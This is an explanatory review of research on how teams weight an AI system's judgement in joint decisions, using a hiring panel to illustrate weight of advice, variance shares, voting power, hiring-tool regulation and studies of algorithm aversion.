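# AI Weight in Team Decisions: Effects on Trust and Responsibility

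## AI as a participant in team decisions

A team that uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system to make decisions has to settle how much weight to give the system's judgement. Some teams write the weight down, for instance as 30% of a candidate's score. Others leave it to whoever chairs the meeting or never discuss it, and then it depends on habit and the mood of the day. Researchers in organisational psychology, management and human-computer interaction study this weight and how it affects the quality of decisions, people's trust in the AI and each other, and whom they blame when a decision goes wrong. Much of this work builds on older research about how people take advice from other people.

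A hiring panel might consist of the department head, a human resources (HR) manager and a future colleague of the new hire. Each of them scores every candidate from 0 to 100, as does an AI system, and the panel hires anyone who reaches 65. All four roughly agree on most candidates, but one candidate gets 45 from the department head, 60 from the HR manager, 75 from the future colleague and 90 from the AI.

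Whether she is hired now depends on how the panel combines the four scores, even if no one changes their score. The three people's scores average 60, so without the AI she is rejected. If the AI's score makes up 10% of the final score and the people's average makes up the rest, she gets 63 and is still rejected. At 30%, she gets 69 and is hired. These percentages are assigned weights, meaning the share of a joint decision that a team formally gives to the AI. If all four instead vote for the candidates they scored at 65 or above, the vote on her is tied two to two, and the panel may not have a written rule for breaking ties.

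### Delegation, sequence and aggregation

*Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh, 2019) identifies three structures for combining human and AI decisions.

Under full delegation, the AI decides alone. The candidate who scored 90 gets the job, and the three people never look at her file. They still shaped the process by choosing the system and setting the threshold at 65, but they had no part in evaluating her.

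In a sequential structure, either the AI or the team goes first, and the other works from the result. The AI might cut 400 applications to ten, and the panel then interviews those ten. Or the panel might pick five people it would be glad to work with and let the AI rank them. Whoever goes first limits the other's choices, which is easy to overlook. If the AI drops an applicant at the first stage, it has in effect had full authority over that applicant, even if the company's policy is that people make the final decision.

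In aggregation, the people and the AI each judge the same candidate, and a rule such as an average or a vote combines their judgements into one decision. The weighted scores above and the tied vote are examples.

According to Shrestha and colleagues, the right structure for a decision depends on five factors: how precisely the range of possible decisions can be specified, how well people can interpret the process and its outcome, how many alternatives there are, how quickly an answer is needed, and whether repeating the process gives the same answer. In hiring, a company with four thousand applications for warehouse jobs and a Friday deadline has reason to delegate the decision to an AI, or at least to have one screen the applications first. When it is choosing among four finalists for finance director, any of whom may ask for reasons, it has more reason to leave the decision to people.

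The framework predates today's general-purpose chatbots, and real panels mix its categories. If an AI explains its score of 90 during the discussion and the panel then averages that score with the others, the AI has acted both in sequence and in aggregation.

### An adviser is not a voter

Most experiments on the subject use what psychologists call a judge-advisor system. One party, the judge, makes the decision and may take all, some or none of the other party's advice. The panel becomes such a system, with the AI as advisor, if the department head alone decides after seeing the AI's score of 90. She might raise her own score from 45 to 55 and still turn the candidate down.

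A team that votes or averages differs from a judge in three ways that matter for everything measured later. The judge decides how much weight to give the AI for each candidate after seeing its recommendation, and can give it none. A voting or averaging team sets the AI's weight in advance and applies it to every case, including the awkward ones. The judge also sees the AI's advice before deciding, whereas members of an averaging team can record their scores before seeing anyone else's. Finally, the judge decides alone, while a panel has to accept a result that some of its members opposed.

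Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measured how much the choice between two arrangements can matter. They used 10 datasets with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on questions such as whether a skin lesion is cancerous or a video is a deepfake. In one arrangement, a person saw the AI's recommendation and then decided. In the other, a person and the AI judged separately, and a second person broke the tie if they disagreed. This amounts to a majority vote among two people and an AI, except that the second person is needed only when the first two votes differ.

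The vote was more accurate than people advised by the AI in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points when the researchers pooled them. The gain came from cases in which the AI contradicted a person and was right. People who received the AI's answer as advice switched to it only 34% of the time, while tiebreakers, who had not seen it, chose the same answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, advised people did better, rejecting its answer in 80% of cases, compared with only 47% for tiebreakers. The vote was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. With a much worse AI, advised people might well have been more accurate.

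Berger and colleagues assembled the votes afterwards from judgements people had made on their own, so nobody argued, deferred to a senior colleague or resented being outvoted. The vote also takes more human work, since it required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

Few studies of "human-AI teams" examine panels in which an AI has a vote. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) classified the experiments in 53 papers and found that 34 of the papers paired one person with one AI. In the largest group, 18 studies, the AI assists and a human makes the final decision, which is close to the judge-advisor system. None of the experiments had pooled interdependence, where each member contributes to the result without interacting with the others. The search covered only papers that use the phrase "human-AI team", so it excluded work on combining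 judgements under other labels. Still, much of what researchers know about AI in teams comes from pairs, and applying it to a panel of three requires some care.

### How common AI team members are

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many firms already speak of AI as a member of staff. Far fewer let it decide anything.

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in HR and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. In the survey, 23% said their organisation lists AI agents (software that can take actions by itself, not just return text in a conversation) on its organisational or workflow charts, and 31% said its leaders present AI as an employee or teammate. The paper is a preliminary draft. It gives January 2025 as the start of the survey and also describes an experiment in which managers review an "AI employee's" documents.

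The researchers recruited the managers through a business expert network. All worked in the private sector, and about 60% had graduate degrees. They worked in the United States, Canada and the European Union, according to *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass's account of the research for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The 23% is a share of managers, not companies. Large firms put agents on their charts more often than small ones and employ more managers, so the share of companies is probably lower.

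An AI's place on the organization chart reveals little about its weight in decisions. Wiles and colleagues describe an invented finance agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders, recommends whether to pay and handles some low-stakes steps without asking anyone. It cannot release a payment without a human manager's signature. Despite the agent's job title, the payment decision still follows the sequential structure, in which the AI recommends and a human decides.

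A larger survey shows the same gap between title and authority. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,102 people in 116 countries, collected in spring 2025 for MIT Sloan Management Review and the Boston Consulting Group. Agentic AI was in use at 35% of organisations, and 76% of respondents saw it as more like a coworker than a tool. Only 10% agreed that AI systems have decision-making authority now, though 35% expected them to have it in three years. The consulting group sponsored the research and also sells AI projects, which is a reason for caution about the enthusiastic answers but little reason to doubt the 10% figure. *Business leaders still don't trust AI agents, Harvard survey shows* (Kulp, 2025) reports similar results from a survey by the software firm Workato and Harvard Business Review, in which companies were testing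 agents but had not put them in charge of core business functions.

AI systems have become more capable since most of these people answered. By late 2026, AI agents can work through long, multi-step professional tasks with little supervision. Berger and colleagues report that AI performs as well as people, and sometimes better, in medical diagnosis, geopolitical forecasting and detecting misinformation. A panel that gives its AI no say may therefore be ignoring the best judgement available to it, which was a less common worry in 2019.

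### What different studies can show

Researchers cannot easily persuade a company to hire half its staff with an AI vote and half without, so they use several other methods, each of which limits the conclusions they can draw.

In a vignette study, people read about a situation and judge it without taking part. A researcher might tell half the readers that a hiring panel gave its AI 10% of the score, tell the other half 70%, and ask who deserves the blame for a bad hire. If the descriptions are otherwise identical, any difference in the answers beyond chance comes from the AI's weight. The method suits questions about blame and fairness, where the researcher wants to know what onlookers think. It is much weaker evidence about behaviour, because readers have no candidate of their own to defend and lose nothing by claiming that they would have overruled the AI.

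A laboratory task with real advice gets closer to behaviour. Participants estimate something, see the advice, and give a final estimate. If the researcher knows the right answer, the data show how far each person's estimate moved and whether the change made it more accurate. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, reviewed 143 studies of advice between people and found that 81.8% used laboratory experiments. The typical participant in this work is alone, decides within minutes, gets advice from an anonymous stranger and holds no position in any organisation. Our department head, by contrast, has a budget, a reputation, and two colleagues she will see again tomorrow. Field research does include managers and executives, but often by asking them afterwards whose advice they sought. Kämmer and colleagues therefore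 treat the two traditions as complementary.

In the field experiment *The Cybernetic Teammate*, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day on real product problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool, and expert evaluators who did not know the conditions graded the results. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. The difference between pairs with AI and pairs without it was not statistically significant. The experiment provides good evidence on what an AI contributes to professional work, but little on the effects of giving its judgement more or less weight, because the AI supplied ideas and text, people decided what to submit, and the researchers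 did not vary how much the AI's judgement counted.

In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 studies of human-AI teaming from 2015 to 2025, of which 19% concerned games and entertainment and 9% healthcare. Performance was the main topic of 24 studies, trust of 15, and ethics, which includes judgements of responsibility, of five. There is little research on who is responsible for a joint decision compared with research on the quality of the decision.

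The age of the evidence is also a problem. The Procter & Gamble experiment ran from May to July 2024 with a tool built on GPT-4, a model well behind those of late 2026. Most of the datasets that Berger and colleagues reused come from studies published between 2019 and 2024, so their 77% applies to the systems in those studies and should not be used as a current figure. Findings about how accurate an AI is, or how much it adds to a team, go out of date quickly. Findings about people, such as their reluctance to abandon a first opinion, probably last longer, although people who have worked with a good AI for a year may not treat its advice as participants did in 2019.

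Suppose the panel has given its AI 30% of the score and the divisive candidate gets the job. If the HR manager saw the AI's score of 90 before settling on 60, the AI's influence was larger than 30%. The department head may have lost trust in the AI, or in the colleague who sided with it. If the new hire turns out badly, a person has to answer for the decision, because the AI cannot face consequences such as losing a job.

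## Three measures of how much an AI counts

Researchers describe an AI's influence on a decision with three main measures. One is assigned weight, such as the hiring panel's 30%. Weight of advice (WOA) is how far a person moves towards the AI's answer after seeing it. Voting power is how often a member's vote changes the outcome. All three are percentages or fractions, so they are easy to confuse, but an AI with 30% on one measure can have 0% or nearly 100% on another.

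### Assigned weight

For a team that averages scores, the assigned weight is *w* in this formula:

Final score = *w* × AI's score + (1 − *w*) × people's average score

The divisive candidate, with 90 from the AI and an average of 60 from the people, reaches the threshold of 65 once *w* is one sixth, or about 17%. A panel would therefore hire her whether it gave the AI a weight of 20% or 40%, but would reject her at 15%.

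### Weight of advice

Researchers calculate WOA from a person's answers before and after the advice. Suppose the HR manager scores another candidate 60, learns that the AI gave him 80, and settles on 66. She has moved 6 of the 20 points between them:

WOA = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate) = (66 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.3

A WOA of 0 means she ignored the AI, and a WOA of 1 means she adopted its score. Judge-advisor experiments usually use this measure. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets that used it. On average, people moved between 32% and 48% of the way toward the advice, depending on how good the advisor sounded.

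Her 66 is also 70% of her own 60 plus 30% of the AI's 80, the same form as the panel's formula. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) states that if people actually average their own forecast with the advice, WOA equals the weight they put on the advice.

Assigned weight and WOA can also combine. If all three people see the AI's scores before giving their own and each moves 30% of the way towards them, the AI affects the total both directly and through their scores. Its combined weight is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, so a panel that believes it has capped the AI at 30% has given it about half. If only the HR manager sees the AI's scores first, the combined weight is 37%.

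WOA needs a first estimate because a final answer close to the AI's does not by itself show that the AI influenced it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) gives this as the reason for using the measure. If the AI's estimate is 90 and the HR manager's final answer is 88, she may have started at 50 and moved nearly all the way (a WOA of 0.95), or she may have started at 88 and not moved (a WOA of 0).

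Yes-or-no decisions raise the same problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found two common substitutes for WOA. The agreement fraction is how often people's decisions match the AI's, and the switch fraction is how often people change their first decision after seeing the AI's. People can agree with the AI by coincidence. The switch fraction avoids that problem but depends on how often the person and the AI initially disagree. Someone who disagrees with the AI on 20% of candidates and always switches has a switch fraction of only 20%. Twenty of the 22 experiments recorded a decision before and after the advice. Real panels rarely record both, so nobody can calculate these figures for them later.

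### Where weight of advice breaks down

If the AI and the HR manager both start at 60, the formula divides by zero, so researchers usually drop such cases. These made up 2.33% of the answers in *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice, and 0.67% in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* The loss is small, but it limits WOA to disagreements. An AI that confirms the HR manager's score may make her much surer of it, and WOA doesn't measure that.

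Near-agreement causes more problems, because a small change in her answer can produce an extreme WOA. If she starts at 60, the AI estimates 61 and she ends at 63, her WOA is 3. If she ends at 58, it is −2. Neither value is very informative, since she has moved only two or three points on a 100-point scale.

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 26% of WOAs fell below 0 or above 1. The 89 participants used a slider to estimate the proportions of blue and orange pixels in displays, saw a computer's recommendation and answered again. The researchers attributed much of this to the imprecision of a computer mouse when the advice lies close to the first answer. The explanation fits their data, since values above 1 made up 14.3% of responses when the recommendations were accurate but 6.9% when they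 were often far off.

Researchers have no common rule for values outside the range. Take someone who starts at 60, sees advice of 80 and ends at 54:

- The formula gives −0.3. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) would keep that value, because it cuts off only values beyond 5 in either direction.
- *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* would record 0, since it moves outlying values to the nearer end of the range.
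- *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* would delete the case.
- *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* uses absolute distances, which turn the result into +0.3, as if the person had moved towards the advice.

The choice usually affects few cases, about 3% in two of these studies. It matters a good deal when a study uses a slider and a quarter of the values are out of range. It also affects interpretation, because a negative WOA may be a slip of the hand or a real reaction against the adviser. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, treats negative values as a sign of distrust.

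Managers with the same average WOA can also use the AI's advice differently. For example, two managers each give ten candidates a first score of 60, the AI scores each candidate 80, and the passing threshold is 65. Both managers have an average WOA of 0.3. One moves 30% of the way to the AI's score every time, ends at 66 and passes all ten candidates. The other ignores the AI seven times and adopts its score three times, so she passes only three.

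Researchers have not settled how common the second habit is. Love and colleagues report that Soll and Larrick found WOAs clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1, which suggests that people often choose between two answers instead of averaging them. Love and colleagues' own data also had peaks at 0 and 1, but these almost vanished once they stopped moving outlying values to the ends of the range. Steady averaging best described 77 of their 89 participants in at least one of the two phases with accurate recommendations, but only 36 in both. Their participants repeatedly made the same kind of judgement and learned the right answer each time, whereas Soll and Larrick's answered varied questions without feedback. A hiring panel is closer to Soll and Larrick's participants, since it may wait a year to find out whether it chose well.

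Love and colleagues suggest a sturdier measure, the slope of a line fitted to how far a person moved against how far away the advice was. Suppose the HR manager moves 3 points when the AI is 1 point away and 6 points when it is 20 away. Her two WOAs, 3 and 0.3, average 1.65, which is absurd. The slope of the best line through zero is 0.31, because the distant advice counts for far more in fitting it. The slope still hides a mixture of ignoring and adopting advice, so researchers also need to look at the individual points.

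### Averages and the spread of scores

An AI with an assigned weight of 30% may account for more or less than 30% of the differences between candidates. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, examined this problem in composite indices such as university league tables. They point out that in a weighted average, the ratio of two weights is the rate at which points on one score offset points on the other. With weights of 30 and 70, seven extra points from the AI make up for three lost points from the people, but how often a candidate has seven extra points from the AI depends on how widely the AI's scores vary.

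Suppose the AI uses most of the scale, and its scores have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 20 points across candidates. The people's joint score rarely strays far from 60 and has a standard deviation of 5. That is plausible, since averaging three opinions cancels out some of the extremes. If the two sets of scores are independent, their contributions to the variance of the total, which is the square of its standard deviation, simply add up:

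AI: (0.3 × 20)² = 36

People: (0.7 × 5)² = 12.25

AI's share: 36 / (36 + 12.25) ≈ 75%

So the AI largely sets the ranking, although the people hold 70% of the weight. One candidate might score 80 from the AI and 57 from the people, and another 50 from the AI and 67 from the people. The people favour the second candidate by 10 points, twice the standard deviation of their scores, but the first candidate still ranks higher, with a weighted total of 63.9 against 61.9.

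The average level of the AI's scores can affect how many candidates clear a fixed threshold without changing their ranking. If the AI adds 10 points to everyone's score, each total rises by 3, so the ranking stays the same but more candidates clear a threshold of 65.

A panel can correct for unequal spread by rescaling both sets of scores to the same standard deviation before averaging. At a 30% weight, the AI's share of the variance then falls to about 16%, because variance depends on the squares of the weights and 30 to 70 becomes 9 to 49. To give the AI 30% of the variance, the panel would need a weight of about 40%. The panel has to decide whether "30%" means the weight or the share of variance, since neither is the one correct reading. It may also have good reason not to rescale, if the AI's scores vary more because it detects real differences that the people miss.

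Rescaling does not help with correlated scores. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who rates staff by giving equal weight to publications, teaching and administration, all with the same spread. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 and publications are unrelated to either, the squared correlation with the final rating is 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications, so teaching counts almost three times as much as publications despite the equal weights. In the six real indices they studied, stated and actual importance often differed widely, and in most cases no set of non-negative weights could have produced the stated importance.

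There is also no single answer to how much the AI contributed to the panel's totals when its scores are correlated with the people's. If the standard deviations stay at 20 and 5 but the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the AI's scores alone account for 87% of the variance in the totals, and the people's alone account for 61%. The figures add up to more than 100% because each set of scores partly predicts the other.

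Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, offer a correction. They put all scores on the same scale, then use the correlations among them to adjust the weights until each score's correlation with the total is proportional to its intended weight. The method works in their simulated data, but it can produce odd results on a panel. If the people's score should count twice as much as the AI's and the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, the AI's adjusted weight is negative. A better score from the AI would then lower a candidate's total, which would be hard to explain to an applicant. Ten finalists are also too few to estimate the correlation well.

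### Voting power

In a vote, the spread of scores doesn't matter, because an AI score of 66 and one of 100 both count as a yes. Suppose each vote carries the member's assigned weight, and the panel hires a candidate if the yes votes carry more than half the total weight. A member matters only when changing that member's vote would change the result.

The Banzhaf index counts how often a member's vote is decisive. John Banzhaf published it in 1965, and Lionel Penrose had proposed the same idea in 1946. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, define its absolute form as the probability that a vote is decisive if everyone votes independently and at random, with even odds. A member's share of the voting power is their number of decisive votes divided by the total for all members.

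Suppose the AI has a weight of 40 and the three people have 20 each. The people can vote in eight ways. If all three vote yes, they have 60 and win without the AI. If all three vote no, the AI's 40 is not enough. In the other six cases the people are split and whichever side the AI joins wins, so the AI is decisive. A person is decisive only when the other two people both vote against the AI, which happens in two of the eight ways those three can vote. That makes 6 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12 decisive votes, and the AI has half of them.

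If the AI instead has a weight of 10 and each person has 30, any two people have 60 and win, while one person with the AI has only 40. The AI can never change the result, so its voting power is zero despite its weight of 10%. The divisive candidate, with a yes from the AI and the future colleague, gets 60 under the first set of weights and is hired, but gets 40 under the second and is rejected.

With three members weighted 30, 35 and 35, any two make a majority. All three have equal power, whichever of them is the AI.

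| AI's weight | People's weights | Cases in which the AI is decisive | AI's share of voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30, 30, 30 | 0 of 8 | none |
| 25 | 25, 25, 25 | 3 of 8 | one quarter |
| 30 | 35, 35 | 2 of 4 | one third |
| 30 | 23⅓, 23⅓, 23⅓ | 6 of 8 | one half |
| 40 | 20, 20, 20 | 6 of 8 | one half |
| 60 | 13⅓, 13⅓, 13⅓ | 8 of 8 | all |

In a vote with three equally weighted people, the AI has no power if its weight is below 25%, half the power between 25% and 50%, and all of it above 50%. Raising its weight from 24% to 26% therefore gives it half the power, but raising it further to 49% changes nothing. In an average, every percentage point shifts the totals a little. Gelman and colleagues give a similar example from voting theory, in which members have weights of 12, 9, 6 and 2. The member with 2 votes has no power, and the other three have equal power.

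Gelman and colleagues argue mainly against the index, because it is calculated as if voters tossed coins. They tested this assumption on American and European elections and found that it overstates how often large electorates produce close results. The objection also applies to a panel of four, because colleagues who read the same file and sit through the same interview tend to agree. If the AI has a weight of 40 and the three people have 20 each, the AI is decisive exactly when the people are split. That would happen in 75% of cases if they voted by coin toss, but in only 20% if they were unanimous on 80% of candidates.

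The best-known alternative, the Shapley–Shubik index, counts the orders in which members could join a winning side, as *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* explains. It gives the AI the same share in every row of the table, and it also ignores how people actually vote. A panel with records of past votes can count how often the AI's vote changed the outcome.

### What a stated percentage leaves out

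"The AI had 30%" is therefore an incomplete description. In a vote, an AI with 30% has half the total voting power if three colleagues split the other 70% equally, and none if a single manager holds it all. In an average, its effect depends on the spread of the scores and on whether people saw the AI's score before settling their own. If researchers tell readers of a vignette only that an AI "had 30% of the decision", some may picture a minor voice and others a tiebreaker, and their judgements of blame will reflect the difference.

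New York City uses assigned weight to help decide which hiring tools it regulates. Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Employers who use one must commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. Under *The Rules of the City of New York*, a tool meets that description if the employer relies on its output alone, weights it "more than any other criterion", or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the same three tests as current.

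The comparison with other criteria is hard to apply to the hiring panel. The AI's 30% is the largest weight if each person is a separate criterion with 23⅓%, but not if the people's average is one criterion with 70%. The formula and every candidate's total are the same in both cases. In New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, the consultant Brad Schneider raised a related puzzle about a candidate score based 90% on a structured panel interview.

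In *Testimony of Daniel Schwarz*, Schwarz (2023) objected for the New York Civil Liberties Union that an employer could keep two AI tools outside the test by giving them equal weights. He also warned that a tool below the threshold could still affect candidates significantly. The arithmetic supports this warning. An AI score weighted at 30%, alongside a single human score weighted at 70%, falls below the threshold but can still produce three quarters of the variance. The test about overruling human conclusions might catch some of these cases, such as when the AI's score raises a candidate from a human average of 60 to a total of 69.

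Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, report another approach in Connecticut, where a new law, in force from October 2027, requires notice when a tool's output is a substantial factor in altering the outcome of an employment decision. This wording is closer to voting power than to assigned weight because it concerns whether the result would have been different. An employer could estimate this roughly by recalculating past decisions without the AI's scores and counting how many change. The count would be too low if people saw the AI's scores before giving their own, because the AI's scores would already have influenced theirs.

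### Influence before the scoring starts

None of the three measures covers what the AI does before the panel begins. If the AI cuts 400 applicants to ten, the 30% applies only to those ten. WOA cannot be calculated for the other 390 because no person made a first estimate of them, and nobody votes on them.

Screening can even make the AI look less influential than it is. If the AI advances only the applicants it scored highest, its scores for the finalists will be close together. Suppose the standard deviation of its scores drops from 20 to 3, while that of the people's scores stays at 5. With a 30% weight, the AI then accounts for about 6% of the variance among the finalists, so an auditor who looked only at the last round would conclude that the people largely controlled the decision.

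The AI can also shape people's first estimates by summarising the applications or suggesting interview questions. A flattering summary may lead the HR manager to a first estimate of 75. If she then sees the AI's score of 80 and keeps her own, her WOA is 0 despite the summary's influence. To measure this influence, a company could give some panel members the original applications without the summary and compare their scores with their colleagues'. To test the AI's screening, it could add a few randomly chosen rejected applicants to the shortlist, without telling the panel which they are, and see how many the panel would have hired.

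## How much weight people choose to give an AI

Managers usually tell researchers that people should have more weight than an AI in a decision. But people who are shown an AI's advice often follow it more than that answer suggests.

### The 70/30 split

Haesevoets, De Cremer and colleagues (2021) report the most specific figure in *Human-machine collaboration in managerial decision making* (Computers in Human Behavior). In five studies with 1,025 managers, they varied how much weight humans and machines had in managerial decisions and measured how acceptable managers found each split. Acceptance rose with the human share until humans had about 70% of the weight and the machine 30%, then levelled off.

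The flat curve means that, on average, managers found giving an AI 10% of the weight about as acceptable as giving it 30%. The 30% figure is therefore closer to an upper limit, above which acceptance starts to fall, than to the share managers want an AI to have.

Managers also disagree more than the average shows. Haesevoets and colleagues consistently found four classes of managers, who reacted differently as the split changed. The curve can therefore be flat even where managers care about the split. Suppose a company cuts its AI's share from 30% to 10%, and half its managers like the new decision rule more while the other half like it less by the same amount. Average acceptance stays the same, although nobody is indifferent. A hiring panel that adopts 30% because "managers accept it" may have one member who finds it far too high and another who finds it too low.

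In a follow-up, *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Haesevoets and colleagues studied the same question in government. In three studies, people in the UK wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public sector decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts. They preferred AI to give those people input and advice, and found it more suitable for decisions with little ideological charge. They thought AI added less to a decision's legitimacy than the humans did, and that it did so more through the quality of the outcome than through who had a say or how the process ran.

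The British answers may imply a figure below 30%. If an AI shares a decision with three other parties and has less weight than each of them, it must have less than 25%. The 70/30 split from 2021 was between "humans" as a group and "machines". On the hiring panel, an AI with 30% has more weight than any one colleague, and managers who accept 70/30 in the abstract might object to that.

*AI adoption in public administration* reports the views of public sector managers and their staff on AI in internal management. Both groups were sceptical and preferred AI in a supportive role to AI that makes decisions or helps make them. They hesitated more over tasks that call for interpersonal skills. Managers were slightly more willing to introduce extensive AI involvement than staff were to accept it, particularly for technical tasks.

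### Whether the 30% still holds

These later studies support the preference for human control, but they cannot confirm the number. They were about government instead of business, and the British studies surveyed citizens instead of managers. A "supportive role" is also hard to convert into a percentage, because an AI that only advises has an assigned weight of zero but has complete influence if a person always copies its advice.

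The ceiling may well have risen since 2021. *Baruch College* (2025) summarizes a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of two decades of research with over 76,000 participants. The meta-analysis found that negative consumer responses to AI had weakened over time, especially in what people think of AI rather than how they feel about it. AI systems have also improved greatly. However, only one in ten respondents to the 2025 MIT Sloan Management Review survey agreed that AI had decision-making authority at the time. The safest reading is that most groups still want a human majority, and that the 30% figure describes one set of managers in 2021 rather than a constant of human psychology.

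### How far individuals move towards advice

In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, participants came close to reversing the 70/30 split between their own judgment and advice. The researchers estimated the weights by fitting a model of how people combined their first forecast with the advice. When participants saw advice from one source, the estimated weight was 0.65 for an enterprise AI (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.79) and 0.55 for a personal AI (0.36 to 0.70), though both intervals are wide. When participants saw advice from both, they put an estimated 0.37 on the enterprise AI, 0.28 on the personal AI and 0.35 on their own forecast.

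The estimated influence depends on the measure. The average weight of advice (WOA) is 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. Large disagreements usually affect a fitted model more than a simple average of WOAs, which may explain part of the difference between the two measures.

The managers in 2021 may still have reported their preferences accurately. People can ignore an adviser next time, but they can't ignore a fixed weight, so they may reasonably want the fixed weight to be lower than the weight they give an adviser.

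Love and colleagues examine most closely how individuals decide how much weight to give an AI. Each participant judged about a hundred displays in a colour-estimation task. The recommendations were accurate at first, then poor, then accurate again.

| Phase | Error of first answers | Error of the advice | Error of final answers | Average WOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 3.06 | 0.75 | 1.58 | 0.57 |
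| Poor advice | 2.91 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 0.32 |
| Accurate advice again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.79 | 0.46 |

Errors are average distances from the truth, in percentage points. In the first phase, participants roughly halved their error by using the advice, and they could have halved it again by copying it. After the phase of poor advice, they gave less weight to advice as good as in the first phase, and their final answers were worse than in that phase even though their unaided answers had improved.

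Love and colleagues call the typical behaviour an averaging strategy, meaning that a person moves a roughly constant fraction of the distance from their own answer to the AI's. The fraction need not be half. If the HR manager's fraction is 0.4, she moves 4 points towards an AI that is 10 points away and 12 points towards one that is 30 away. When the AI's answer is far from her own, she could instead doubt herself and move by a larger fraction, or doubt the AI and move by a smaller one. Only four participants fitted the self-doubt pattern in both phases with accurate advice, and none fitted the AI-doubt pattern in both.

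Professionals with more varied cases are less consistent in how much weight they give advice. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, general practitioners had an average WOA of 0.54, among the highest in the literature. They ignored the advice completely in 29% of responses, and either ignored it or adopted it in full in more than half, so the average does not mean that they usually gave themselves and the algorithm equal weight.

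### Six studies of credit ratings

Most such experiments last under an hour. *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports six studies that followed people over three sessions as they rated companies' credit with advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were.

*When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, a 2022 conference paper by Lee, Woo and colleagues from the same project, describes the method in detail. Over about two months, 257 students at South Korean universities each rated 30 companies on a 20-step scale. The students and the AI used the same 18 facts about each company, such as its assets and annual sales. Accurate participants earned a bonus. After each first rating, participants saw the AI's rating and could change their own only if they answered yes to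 a question about accepting the advice.

They said they accepted the AI's advice in 2,520 of 7,710 cases, about a third. Having to declare this may have discouraged some people from making small changes, so the figure probably isn't a good guide to how often people would make changes if they didn't have to declare them.

The size of the disagreement had two opposite effects. Each extra step between a person's rating and the AI's raised the chance of acceptance by about 7 percentage points, but people who did accept moved a smaller fraction of the distance when the gap was larger. For example, the HR manager might keep her rating of 60 when the AI gives 64, move to 65 (half the distance) when it gives 70, and move to 70 (a third of the distance) when it gives 90. Love and colleagues found that many of their participants moved a constant fraction of the distance, and earlier studies that they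 review variously found that the fraction rose, fell or stayed the same as the distance grew. The relationship seems to depend on the task and the person.

Over the sessions, people's first ratings became more like the AI's. This influence, like that of a flattering application summary, comes before the first estimate, so WOA doesn't measure it. If the HR manager has learned over a year to score candidates as the AI would, her score also adds less independent information to the panel's average than it did at the start.

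In some of the studies, participants also saw the company's credit score from the previous year. *The Confidence Equation*, the researchers' summary for the Journal of Management Studies, reports that people followed the AI much more readily when its advice was close to last year's score, and relied on their own judgement when the two conflicted. This could mislead a panel, because last year's score and the AI's rating may be based on much the same facts, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

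Full-time employees behaved broadly like the students. People stuck to their first estimates slightly more when the advice came from a human than when it came from the AI, so a special distrust of machines is unlikely to explain the caution in these studies.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use an algorithm's judgement, especially when it is better than the human alternative. They cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average, and note that people often choose the human forecaster anyway. In their experiments, people lost more confidence in an algorithm they had seen make a mistake than in a human who made the same mistake.

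*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported the opposite. In six experiments, lay people moved further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

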